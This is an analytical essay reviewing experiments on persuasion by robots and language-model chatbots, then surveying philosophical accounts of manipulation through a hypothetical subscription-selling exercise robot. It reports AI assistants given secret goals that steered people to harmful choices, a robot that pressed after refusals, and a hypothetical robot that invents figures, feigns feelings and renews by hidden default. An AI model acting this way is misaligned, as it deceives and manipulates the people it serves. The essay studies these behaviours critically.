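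They suggest that the students who played alone happened to be bolder, since this group rated itself as more willing to take risks. But the students gave these ratings after the game, and the two robot groups had the same average rating, so playing beside a robot that commented on their choices may have changed how students saw themselves. In 2023, Di Dio and colleagues found the same pattern as the new study, using characters on a screen. Discouragement reduced risk-taking whether the character was a human or a robot, and encouragement had no significant effect.

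Pepper may have had some authority because it explained the rules, but authority doesn't necessarily make a robot more persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had a robot suggest answers to difficult attention and memory tasks. People followed its suggestions more often when it acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority. It was also more persuasive when it controlled rewards than when it controlled penalties. People may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or they may resent the threat to their freedom, which is the reactance that Ghazali and colleagues measured. Authority made the robot less persuasive than a peer, but it didn't lead people to do the opposite of what the robot suggested.

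### Robots that compose their own arguments

In all these experiments, researchers had written or chosen the robots' words. But in the pilot study by Vonschallen and colleagues, a large language model composed what Pepper told the 12 participants about charities, school lessons and meals.

People moved in the direction the robot suggested in 22 of 36 attempts (61 per cent), most often for the meal (9 of 12) and least often for the charities (6 of 12). On average, the recommended option's share rose by 32 per cent. Because the robot always argued for the option that had received the least, even a small change produces a large percentage increase. For instance, raising a donation from 25 to 35 francs is an increase of 40 per cent but shifts only a tenth of the money. Some of the increase may also be regression to the mean.

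With 12 people, the study is too small to give a useful estimate of how persuasive such a robot is. The margin of error on the 61 per cent would be 16 points either way if the 36 attempts were independent, and it is wider because each person contributed three attempts. The study is also too small to show whether the robot's clothes mattered. Four people complied in nine of 12 attempts when the robot wore a jacket and glasses and had instructions that mentioned them, and another four complied in six of 12 when it wore nothing.

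The transcripts are more informative, because even a few conversations can show what a language model does when told to persuade. Pepper usually asked for small, specific changes, such as ten francs more for one charity. It complimented people whether or not they agreed with it, and it never harshly criticised a decision. But it didn't follow its instructions consistently, so a designer who writes instructions for such a robot doesn't fully control how hard it will push. In one conversation it kept insisting after two clear refusals, while in two others it didn't press its case even though the participant had asked for its opinion.

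Pepper also misheard at least one word in 39 per cent of the utterances people addressed to it. In most of these cases nobody noticed, because its reply made sense anyway. This matters for nudging because an owner can easily decline a robot's suggestion only if the robot understands the refusal. When a scripted robot mishears, its reply is often obviously wrong, but a language model can produce a plausible reply that makes the error hard to notice.

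*The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation* (Seo, 2026), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, examined how a robot's manner affects people's sense of freedom. In the experiment, 20 pairs of students spent 12 minutes thinking of ways to improve campus life with the help of Pepper and a small language model. The robot's instructions were to be direct and "pushy" with half the pairs and warm and patient with the others, to whom it also spoke more slowly.

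Perhaps surprisingly, students with the warm robot reported more frustration of their autonomy than students with the pushy robot, averaging 2.43 on a five-point scale compared with 2.03. The p-value was 0.050, which is probably too low because the analysis treats two students who shared a robot as independent. The two groups were equally satisfied with their autonomy and came up with almost the same number of ideas.

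Seo attributes the frustration to timing. The robot spoke after ten seconds of silence, and pairs with the warm robot paused more often to think, so it kept interrupting them. If this is right, the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of warm or assertive wording, but it suggests that a robot can seem controlling because of when it speaks. Seo didn't measure persuasion. The closest evidence is an observation that students with the assertive robot tended to take up its ideas, while those with the warm robot more often developed their own.

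### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Much larger experiments have used text conversations, since a language model can talk to thousands of people at once. They provide evidence about how persuasive words are without a voice or a body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

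In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Number of people persuading | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
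| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 13 |

The AI that had beaten the debaters still did better after coaching let them practise against it and see what it would have said in their place. It did so even though the debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

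The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the same length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

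This result matters for talking machines because speech is slow. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words over an average conversation of 6.5 turns. A robot would need 11 to 13 minutes to say them at 150 to 180 words a minute, the speeds of the more natural voices that Dubiel and colleagues tested. The typical written conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the other person would have little time to speak. A robot wouldn't have to wait a minute and a half before each reply, as the restricted AI did, so it could probably fit in more claims than that version. But it would lose much of the advantage that made the AI better than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech, and listeners may weigh claims differently from readers.

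In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had talked about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had collected money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity conversation. A robot at home could repeat its arguments every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect.

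Talking with a skilled debater is also an unusually demanding standard, since most people encounter political persuasion through advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

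### Hidden and open persuasion

The participants in Hackenburg's experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but they could see that their partner was arguing for something. A household robot's owner, by contrast, knows that it is a machine but may not know that it is promoting a particular coffee.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hidden aims of this kind in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to imagine making either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one option that was best for the person in the scenario and three that were harmful in some way, for example because they exceeded the budget or led to a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them in writing with an assistant based on GPT-4o,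 and rated them again.

The neutral assistant had instructions to help. A second had a secret goal of steering people towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful purchase | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Moved to the best purchase | 32% | 5% | 4% |
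| Moved to a harmful emotional choice | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional choices) | 3% | 8% | 10% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of harmful purchases with the neutral assistant as 36 per cent instead of 28, but the difference from the other two assistants is large either way. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to an assistant with a hidden aim still called it helpful.

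The list of tactics apparently didn't lead to more harmful choices, and for purchases it made people more suspicious. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. That held in their experiment, but the second assistant was also given the participant's personality traits and told to consider their vulnerabilities before replying. It is unclear whether an assistant with only a commercial preference would be as effective.

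The choices were also hypothetical, so participants had no money to lose if the advice was bad. The products had no brand names, which left participants with little to go on except the descriptions and the assistant's advice. Because the study had no group that decided alone, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from manipulation and how much from the neutral assistant's good advice. The safest conclusion is that people often follow a dishonest adviser when they have no strong preference and no reason for suspicion. A shopper who asks a robot about an unfamiliar product may be in a similar position.

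Intuition may have offered people little protection against an assistant's hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues think that people rely on their intuition more in emotional decisions than in purchases. Across the three assistants, people did move to harmful options less often in emotional decisions, in 32 per cent of cases compared with 49 for purchases. But they also did so less often with the neutral assistant. The gap between the neutral assistant and the one with only a hidden aim was similar for both kinds of decision, at 29 points for emotional decisions and 33 for purchases.

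The experiment also does not show that concealment makes persuasion more effective, because no assistant pursued the same aim openly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems that moved opinions by about 13 points even though people could see that the systems were arguing for a position, so a machine can persuade without hiding its aim.

The sizes of these hidden and open effects can't be compared directly, because one study concerns imaginary choices between unfamiliar options and the other concerns political opinions. A fair test would give two groups the same advice and tell only one group that the assistant earned a commission.

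### What a body adds

The text experiments show that a machine doesn't need a body to be persuasive. Voice assistants, which also lack bodies, led shoppers to choose more expensive upgrades. Few of these studies can show whether a body makes the same words more effective.

A direct test of whether a body makes a message more persuasive would have a robot, a speaker and a screen present the same message. The Paris-Saclay studies compared a robot with a smart speaker but did not establish a difference between them. Three physical robots failed to sway the adults in Vollmer's experiment, so a body alone isn't enough. The discouraging characters in the 2023 balloon study influenced participants from a screen, so that effect doesn't require a body, though it might have been larger with one.

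There is some evidence that having a body helps a robot persuade people. According to Vonschallen and colleagues, an earlier study found that robots with language models engaged people more than voice-only or text-only agents did. People who keep talking to a robot give it more chances to persuade them, though engagement isn't itself persuasion. Ren and Belpaeme found in 2022 that a robot's encouragement increased risk-taking even further when people also had physical contact with the robot, which a chatbot can't offer.

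Research on human speakers gives less reason to expect a large benefit from embodiment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. Video adds a face and a voice to the words, though not a physical presence. A body can also be a drawback. In the pilot with the advising Pepper, one participant complained that the interaction felt "too robot-like".

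Studies of embodiment and studies of capable language models have mostly used different machines. The robots that adults resisted in 2018 named a line and occasionally looked at the participant. The talking doll had a limited stock of phrases, and the Pepper in the balloon game chose from a list of prepared remarks. None of them could answer an objection, so the findings that children conform to robots and adults resist them come from scripted machines. A better language model would probably make little difference in a task like judging lines, where the robot only has to name one, but it could matter a great deal when someone asks why they should change their mind.

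Even the two generative robots are poor guides to current ones. The advising Pepper used a language model from 2024 and paused for about three seconds before replying, which several people complained about. The Delft robot used a much smaller model so that it could respond quickly on local hardware. Vonschallen and colleagues have since built a system for Pepper that replies in less than a second and lets people interrupt it. This removes one of the main obstacles to testing whether AI that is persuasive in writing is also persuasive when it speaks through a robot.

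## What distinguishes manipulation from persuasion

Sabour and colleagues described their shopping assistants with hidden aims as manipulative, while Hackenburg and colleagues described their AI debaters as persuasive. Few people would swap the labels, but the difference is hard to state exactly. The assistants' secrecy, bad advice or psychological tactics could be what made them manipulative.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of what counts as manipulation from that of when and why it is wrong. Someone may think that a robot manipulated its owner and was right to do so. But the answer to one question constrains the answer to the other. Dressing up for a job interview is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, so it would be wrong if manipulation included every other kind of influence and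 were always wrong.

Most philosophers also avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence in the way that murder is defined as wrongful killing. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report Allen Wood's argument for this. People often call something manipulative to explain what is wrong with it, and if the word already meant "wrongful", the explanation would add nothing.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

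Suppose a household robot leads its owner through daily exercises after a knee operation. The subscription is about to run out, and the owner is unsure about continuing. The company that sells it wants as many renewals as possible, and it could have the robot do any of the following:

- It says, "Your knee will probably stiffen again if you stop", which is true.
- It says, "Most people choose the yearly plan", which the company has invented.
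- It says, "I will be sad if you stop", although it has no feelings.
- When the owner agrees to carry on, it says, "Good, I'll renew your plan." It renews for a year, which is the default, without mentioning that the owner could have chosen a single month.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as influencing people by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. The warning about the knee fits this description. Coercion restricts people's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. The robot would coerce its owner if it refused to unlock the front door until the owner renewed. In the four examples, the owner can still say no.

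Deception causes someone to believe something false, as the claim about other customers does. Susser and colleagues treat it as one kind of manipulation. In their example, a person gets a partner to clean the house by lying that their mother is coming to visit. But people can also manipulate others through guilt or fear without saying anything false, so a definition of manipulation has to cover more than lies.

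### Bypassing reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against the then-dominant view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. The best example of bypassing is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy a Coke without thinking about it at all, which would clearly be manipulation. But most real manipulation doesn't work like this. People who give in to a guilt trip, for example, have usually thought about what they are doing.

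Gorin imagines a presidential candidate who quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives, but privately doubts that God exists. He plausibly manipulates the people who vote for him as a result. Yet he doesn't bypass their reasoning, because his strategy works only if they conclude that he shares their values and that this is a reason to vote for him.

A natural reply is that he subverts their reasoning. Gorin considers several things this could mean, such as stirring up panic or another state of mind that interferes with clear thinking. But some manipulators only exploit a bias that is already there. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a dying 90-year-old. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down.

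Subverting could also mean preventing people from reaching the conclusion that their own beliefs and values support. The doctor does this, since his patient wants any treatment that might help. However, this reading leaves out manipulators who exploit mistaken beliefs. On the widest reading, a manipulator keeps people from doing what they have reason to do, whatever they believe.

Gorin's counterexample to the widest reading is a political candidate who cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she finds out which other policies are most popular, argues persuasively for them and is elected. Most of her voters oppose the environmental policies she then enacts. Gorin adds that the popular policies are also the right ones, so voters who supported her because of them had good reasons. The candidate still seems to have manipulated them.

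This example isn't conclusive, because the candidate hid her main priority, which voters could have used in deciding. Another of Gorin's cases avoids the problem. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, so that you will trust them. They then have to leave the country and never tell the lie. All the advice was good, but if you learned of the plan, you could reasonably say they had been manipulating you.

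Some philosophers count any non-rational influence as manipulation, which includes too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, but they aren't obviously manipulative. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, points out that flirtatiously asking someone on a date needn't be manipulative either. One could reply that an emotional appeal is rational when the emotion fits the situation, but deciding which emotions fit is close to the original question of what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion.

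### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision.

This explains why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them. They thought they knew why they had acted, and they were wrong. It also fits the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which most people mentioned no sign of the assistants' hidden aims.

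Guilt trips are the main difficulty. Barnhill describes a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes on holiday, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing and still give in. In Barnhill's draft, the father actually wants her to save money, so he is at least hiding his motive. But in the later version that Klenk (2021) quotes in *(Online) manipulation*, he really thinks her destination is dangerous.

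Nagging is usually just as open. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a doll urged children once a minute to look in a box, and both the aim and the method were plain. Some philosophers therefore require only that manipulators hide their intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly are usually trying to hide it and failing. They would call such people manipulative but say their attempts at manipulation have failed. This explanation doesn't fit the father well, because he never tried to hide anything and he got what he wanted.

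Klenk objects more generally that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it takes place depends on whether the victim notices, when it ought to depend on what the manipulator does. Klenk worries that this makes victims partly responsible and encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating manipulators. But deception also fails if the victim sees through it, and nobody concludes that fraud victims are to blame. The guilt trips are better evidence against the account than this argument.

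Hidden influence seems to be an important kind of manipulation but not the only one. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can still call open guilt trips a mild form of coercion, a reply that Jongepier and Klenk consider. This seems less natural, because the daughter keeps all her options.

### Trickery

Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago tricks Othello into a belief about his wife that Iago knows is false and a jealousy that Iago knows is unwarranted.

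On this account, emotional appeals can be honest. Barnhill compares the father in the holiday story with a father who tells his daughter that she was wrong to embezzle money from her employer. Both fathers make their daughters feel guilty, but only the embezzler has done something that calls for guilt, and Barnhill thinks only the father in the holiday story is manipulative.

In two further examples from Barnhill, a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing to attract buyers is manipulating them, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window isn't. A plausible explanation is that the smell is relevant to whether you want a cookie but not to whether you should buy a house. In the experiment by Dubiel and colleagues, the natural-sounding voice that made people choose one meal over another is more like the smell in the house, because it has nothing to do with the food.

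In Noggle's 1996 version, the test is whether the manipulator considers the belief or emotion faulty. This gives the wrong result in the later version of the holiday story, where the father sincerely believes that his daughter ought to feel very guilty. Other philosophers ask whether the emotion is in fact inappropriate. That solves the problem, but it means that people can manipulate others while sincerely trying to make them see things correctly.

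Barnhill also argues that the account counts too much as manipulation. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a president that a decision that looks tough would win votes, knowing that the president will then put re-election ahead of more important matters. The president's desires fall short of the ideal, but the adviser has only appealed to self-interest. Barnhill therefore adds that the shortcoming must be of a kind that typically goes against the person's own interests, or be likely to do so in the circumstances.

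Pressure is harder to explain as trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." If the threat is genuine, she believes something true and is right to be worried. He seems to be manipulating her without tricking her.

### Pressure

In an influential account from 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug. His doctor makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Faden and her colleagues conclude that cases like this, which fall between persuasion and coercion, are manipulation.

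The view that manipulation is a form of pressure explains nagging and emotional blackmail, where someone makes it unpleasant to refuse. But it doesn't explain Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello to be jealous. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow offered a definition of this kind in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. It covers far more of the clear cases than either account alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

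Noggle has since tried to unite the trickery and pressure accounts of manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a 2025 book, he defended the "Mistake Account", on which all manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a person may know they should refuse but give in because they can't bear any more nagging.

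Giving in isn't always a mistake, however. If a friend really will sulk for a week, going to their party may be the sensible choice. Noggle could say that the friend isn't manipulating anyone in that case, only offering an unpleasant bargain. But then some standard examples of emotional blackmail wouldn't count as manipulation, including the husband's if his threat is real.

### Carelessness

Klenk thinks that these accounts look in the wrong place. They ask what manipulators are trying to do to people's minds, when what matters is something that manipulators fail to care about. Klenk sets two conditions for a manipulative action:

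1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk compares manipulation with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. In the same way, a manipulator may give you good reasons, bad ones or none, depending on what works. A persuader wants you to change your mind because you see the reasons for it.

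Klenk's account deals well with cases that cause trouble for the others. The father uses guilt because it works, whether or not he hides it. A politician who argues well for protecting the environment, but would argue the opposite if it won more votes, is also careless in Klenk's sense. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) now prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" made people think of laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

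Someone can care about another person's reasons without caring whether that person sees them. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may sincerely want children to be healthy, but hasn't chosen the arrangement to show them why salad is good for them. Klenk counts this as manipulation. By the same standard, much of what parents do to get small children dressed in the morning is also manipulation.

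The account therefore covers a lot of harmless behaviour. If you tell a joke to cheer up a friend, you probably don't consider whether it reveals reasons to be cheerful. Klenk answers that manipulation isn't wrong by definition and that much of it is permissible. That is consistent, but most people who call a robot manipulative mean it as a criticism. Klenk acknowledges that it is still hard to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

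### Doing without a definition

Perhaps every definition of manipulation has counterexamples because manipulation is not a single thing. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman listed features associated with it, such as deceptiveness, ulterior motives, playing on irrational impulses and making it awkward to say no. Ackerman argued that none of these features is necessary or sufficient. Some combinations clearly amount to manipulation, but there is no rule for identifying which ones.

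Shlomo Cohen developed a similar view in a 2025 book. He argues that influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unifies the concept.

Jongepier and Klenk quote a comparison with mountains that the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell originally made about epiphanies. There is no exact point at which a hill becomes a mountain, but geologists can still study mountains. They also note that if no feature is common to all manipulation, there may be no single reason why it is wrong.

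Others leave open whether a definition is possible and argue that we can manage without one. Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem.

### The verdicts on the robot

The table applies each account to the four things the robot might say. It treats the company's aims as the robot's, because whether a machine must have its own intentions in order to manipulate people is a separate question. "Bypassing" has its literal meaning here, and "subverting" means keeping people from doing what they really have reason to do.

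| Account | True warning about the knee | Invented "most people choose the yearly plan" | "I will be sad if you stop" | Yearly renewal by unmentioned default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | Yes, for the choice of a year |
| Subverting reason | No | Yes | If guilt distorts the decision | If a month would suit the owner better |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | If the owner doesn't see what the robot is doing | Probably |
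| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | If the company wants the owner to overlook the choice |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Carelessness | Depends on why the company chose it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resemblance to clear cases | Slight | Strong | Strong | Moderate |

The false claim that most customers chose the plan is the easiest to classify. It gives the owner false evidence but doesn't bypass their reasoning, since an owner may sensibly treat other customers' choices as a sign that the plan is good. The owner has no easy way to find out that the claim is false. It puts little pressure on the owner, because the other customers will never know what the owner chose.

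A robot that tells its owner "I will be sad if you stop" is using trickery, even if the owner knows that the robot feels nothing. People can feel guilty about disappointing a machine without believing that it has feelings, and the company knows that the guilt is misplaced. But because this owner knows that the robot feels nothing, the influence may not count as hidden. The same words might be honest if the owner's sister said them and meant them.

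The accounts differ most over the default. The owner decides to continue but never decides to commit to a year, so in one respect the robot has bypassed the owner's reasoning more completely than a lie would. Yet it has said nothing false and made no option unpleasant. On the hidden-influence account, much depends on how easily the owner could have found the monthly plan. Similar disagreements arise over nudges in general.

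The true warning can be manipulative only if the company didn't care whether it was true. Suppose the company tested fifty sentences on its customers and kept the warning because it sold the most renewals, and would have used a false sentence just as readily if that had sold more. If a physiotherapist had written the same words to help patients understand the risk, they would be ordinary persuasion. The owner can't tell these cases apart and benefits from the information in both, so "manipulation" seems a strong word for what the owner experiences. The company's indifference is still a good reason not to trust the next thing its robot says.

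A true warning can also mislead by leaving something out. If the owner could do the same exercises without the robot, and the company hopes they won't think of it, the warning would also count as trickery, because it falsely implies that only the subscription can prevent a stiff knee.

An account that includes both trickery and pressure seems to match ordinary judgements best. On this account, the invented majority and the appeal to sadness are manipulative, the honest warning is not, and whether the default is depends on what the company was trying to do. The carelessness account is more useful for judging how a company chooses its robot's words than for judging a single sentence. It also requires evidence that a transcript can't provide, such as records of which lines the company tested and why it kept some of them.

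### Why manipulation is wrong

Suppose the owner renews because the robot said it would be sad, then keeps exercising and makes a full recovery. Whether the company did anything wrong depends on what makes manipulation wrong and how strong the objection to it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how strongly manipulation might be wrong with an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, the interrogator would have to let the bomb explode. Few philosophers accept this. If manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, there is always a moral reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. The interrogator does the right thing, but should use an honest method if one would work as well. If manipulation is wrong only *prima facie*, there is a presumption against it, but some circumstances cancel that presumption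 completely. In those circumstances, the interrogator has no reason to prefer honesty.

Marcia Baron combines the last two views. She sees nothing wrong with a footballer's feint or a film that plays on the audience's emotions, so the presumption that manipulation is wrong disappears in such cases. Where the presumption holds, manipulation always counts against an action, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it.

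Harm is the most obvious reason to object to manipulation. People who followed a dishonest shopping assistant's advice in real life would waste their money. But most people think manipulation can be wrong even when it does no harm, as in the case of the company and the owner with the healthy knee. In one of Barnhill's examples, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Even people who approve might think it would have been better to convince him.

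*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes a broader argument from welfare. Manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who are likely to know less about those lives, so even well-meant manipulation is risky. On this argument, manipulation is still only usually wrong, because an outsider sometimes knows better, as a physiotherapist does about a patient's knees.

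Many philosophers instead object that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. This explains why a patient's consent to an operation may be invalid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. It also explains why the company may have wronged the owner, who benefited but decided to continue because of misplaced guilt.

However, manipulation can support autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Gorin gives the example of a doctor who words information so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice that fits the patient's considered judgement. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but isn't wrong, even *pro tanto*. Others would say that the friend and the doctor briefly reduce a person's autonomy to protect it in the long run, so there is still a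 reason against what they do.

Sarah Buss makes the more basic objection that manipulators usually leave the choice to the other person, and that people who govern their own lives wouldn't want to get rid of all manipulation, because romance often involves some. A defender of the autonomy account can answer that someone who acts on false information is less able to achieve their own aims, even if the choice is still theirs. This is convincing for the invented majority, but less so for an owner who sees through the robot's sadness and renews anyway. If manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy, then it is usually wrong, but it is always wrong *pro tanto* only if every instance reduces autonomy at least briefly. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, so researchers need evidence to show that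 a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

The remaining major objection is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The idea goes back to Kant, who held that we must not treat people merely as means. This objection doesn't depend on the outcome, so it applies whether the manipulation helps the owner recover or leads to a wasted purchase.

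Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because manipulators use other people's ability to act for reasons, which remains intact, for their own purposes. He thinks this is true even of manipulators who want to help, because they still impose their own aim that the person should achieve a certain goal. His account avoids the conclusion a strict Kantian might draw that only unemotional argument is acceptable, which would rule out too much of normal life.

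Renzo holds that all manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, although a good enough outcome may still justify it. This is plausible only on a fairly narrow definition of manipulation. Combined with Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness, it would imply that there is something wrong with telling a joke to cheer up a friend. Klenk doesn't accept that implication. In Klenk's view, manipulation is wrong when the situation calls for persuasion, which it does more often the better someone can understand and respond to reasons. A parent may therefore distract a toddler in ways that would insult a teenager.

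Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, not because it involves a special wrong of its own. The company's invented statistic plausibly violates a right not to be lied to, and the silent renewal might violate a right to know what one is buying. It is harder to say which right the robot violates by pretending to be sad when its owner knows it is pretending. Gibert would have to identify one or accept that the pretence does not wrong the owner.

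## When a nudge is manipulative

The exercise robot's yearly renewal is the hardest of the four cases to judge, because someone has to choose a renewal period and it isn't obvious why it would be wrong for the company to choose the one it prefers. Defenders of nudging have generalized this argument.

### Some option has to come first

Applied to the robot, the argument runs as follows:

1. A robot that offers several options has to mention one of them first, and something has to happen if the owner doesn't choose.
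2. Whichever option gets this position, some owners will take it for that reason.
3. The company therefore can't avoid influencing owners in a way that has nothing to do with the merits of the options.
4. If an influence is unavoidable, exerting it on purpose isn't manipulative.
5. So the company doesn't manipulate anyone when it picks the order or the default on purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. A doctor describing an operation has to give its survival rate or its death rate, and even if she gives both, she has to put one first.

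The encyclopedia's reply challenges the fourth premise. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The crowd would have jostled the rival anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones for pushing him out.

A defender can answer that Jones not only bumped someone on purpose but also pushed harder than the crowd would have, and did so to harm a rival. If he were about to fall against either a frail passenger or a sturdy one, and deliberately steered towards the sturdy one, nobody would blame him. Similarly, a company that makes the monthly plan the default because it knows most knees recover within a month does better than one that chooses by tossing a coin. The subway story refutes the fourth premise, but not the weaker claim that setting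 a default on purpose isn't wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends on which default the company sets and why, and the inevitability argument gives no way to judge that.

The first premise also covers less than it seems to. A robot has to name one plan first because it can't say two things at once, although it could vary the order at random. But it can still ask "One month or a year?" and let the plan lapse if nobody answers. Inevitability might excuse naming the yearly plan first, but not leaving out the monthly plan.

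### Whether the owner can easily resist

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy to avoid but admit that they have no clear definition of this. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, supplies one. An influence is easy to resist if people who don't want to go along with it can refuse without effort, which requires three things:

- They are able to notice the pressure.
- They are able to stop themselves from giving in.
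- Nothing in the situation makes either of these much harder, such as hurry, tiredness, anxiety, distraction or deference to an apparent authority.

Saghai uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that leaves every option open but fails this test. For example, a television advertisement for a medicine is hard, though not impossible, to resist when it shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice reads out the side effects.

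If the robot says "I'll renew your plan for a year", an owner who wants only a month will probably object. Saghai cites evidence that the mind monitors for mismatches between what people want and what they are about to do, even when nobody has told them they are being influenced. But if the robot says only "I'll renew your plan", the owner has no mismatch to notice. The same sentence could also be a nudge before a hard set of exercises and a prod afterwards, when the owner is tired and, after weeks of taking instructions from the robot, may treat it as an authority.

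However, the test doesn't apply to an owner who has never thought about the length of the plan, and so has no contrary wish for the default to overcome. Saghai accepts this, and doesn't count influences that create a preference from nothing as nudges. Yet such owners may well be the customers whom a default affects most. Saghai also judges influences on groups by how the average member would cope, so an influence can pass the test even if some people find it very hard to resist.

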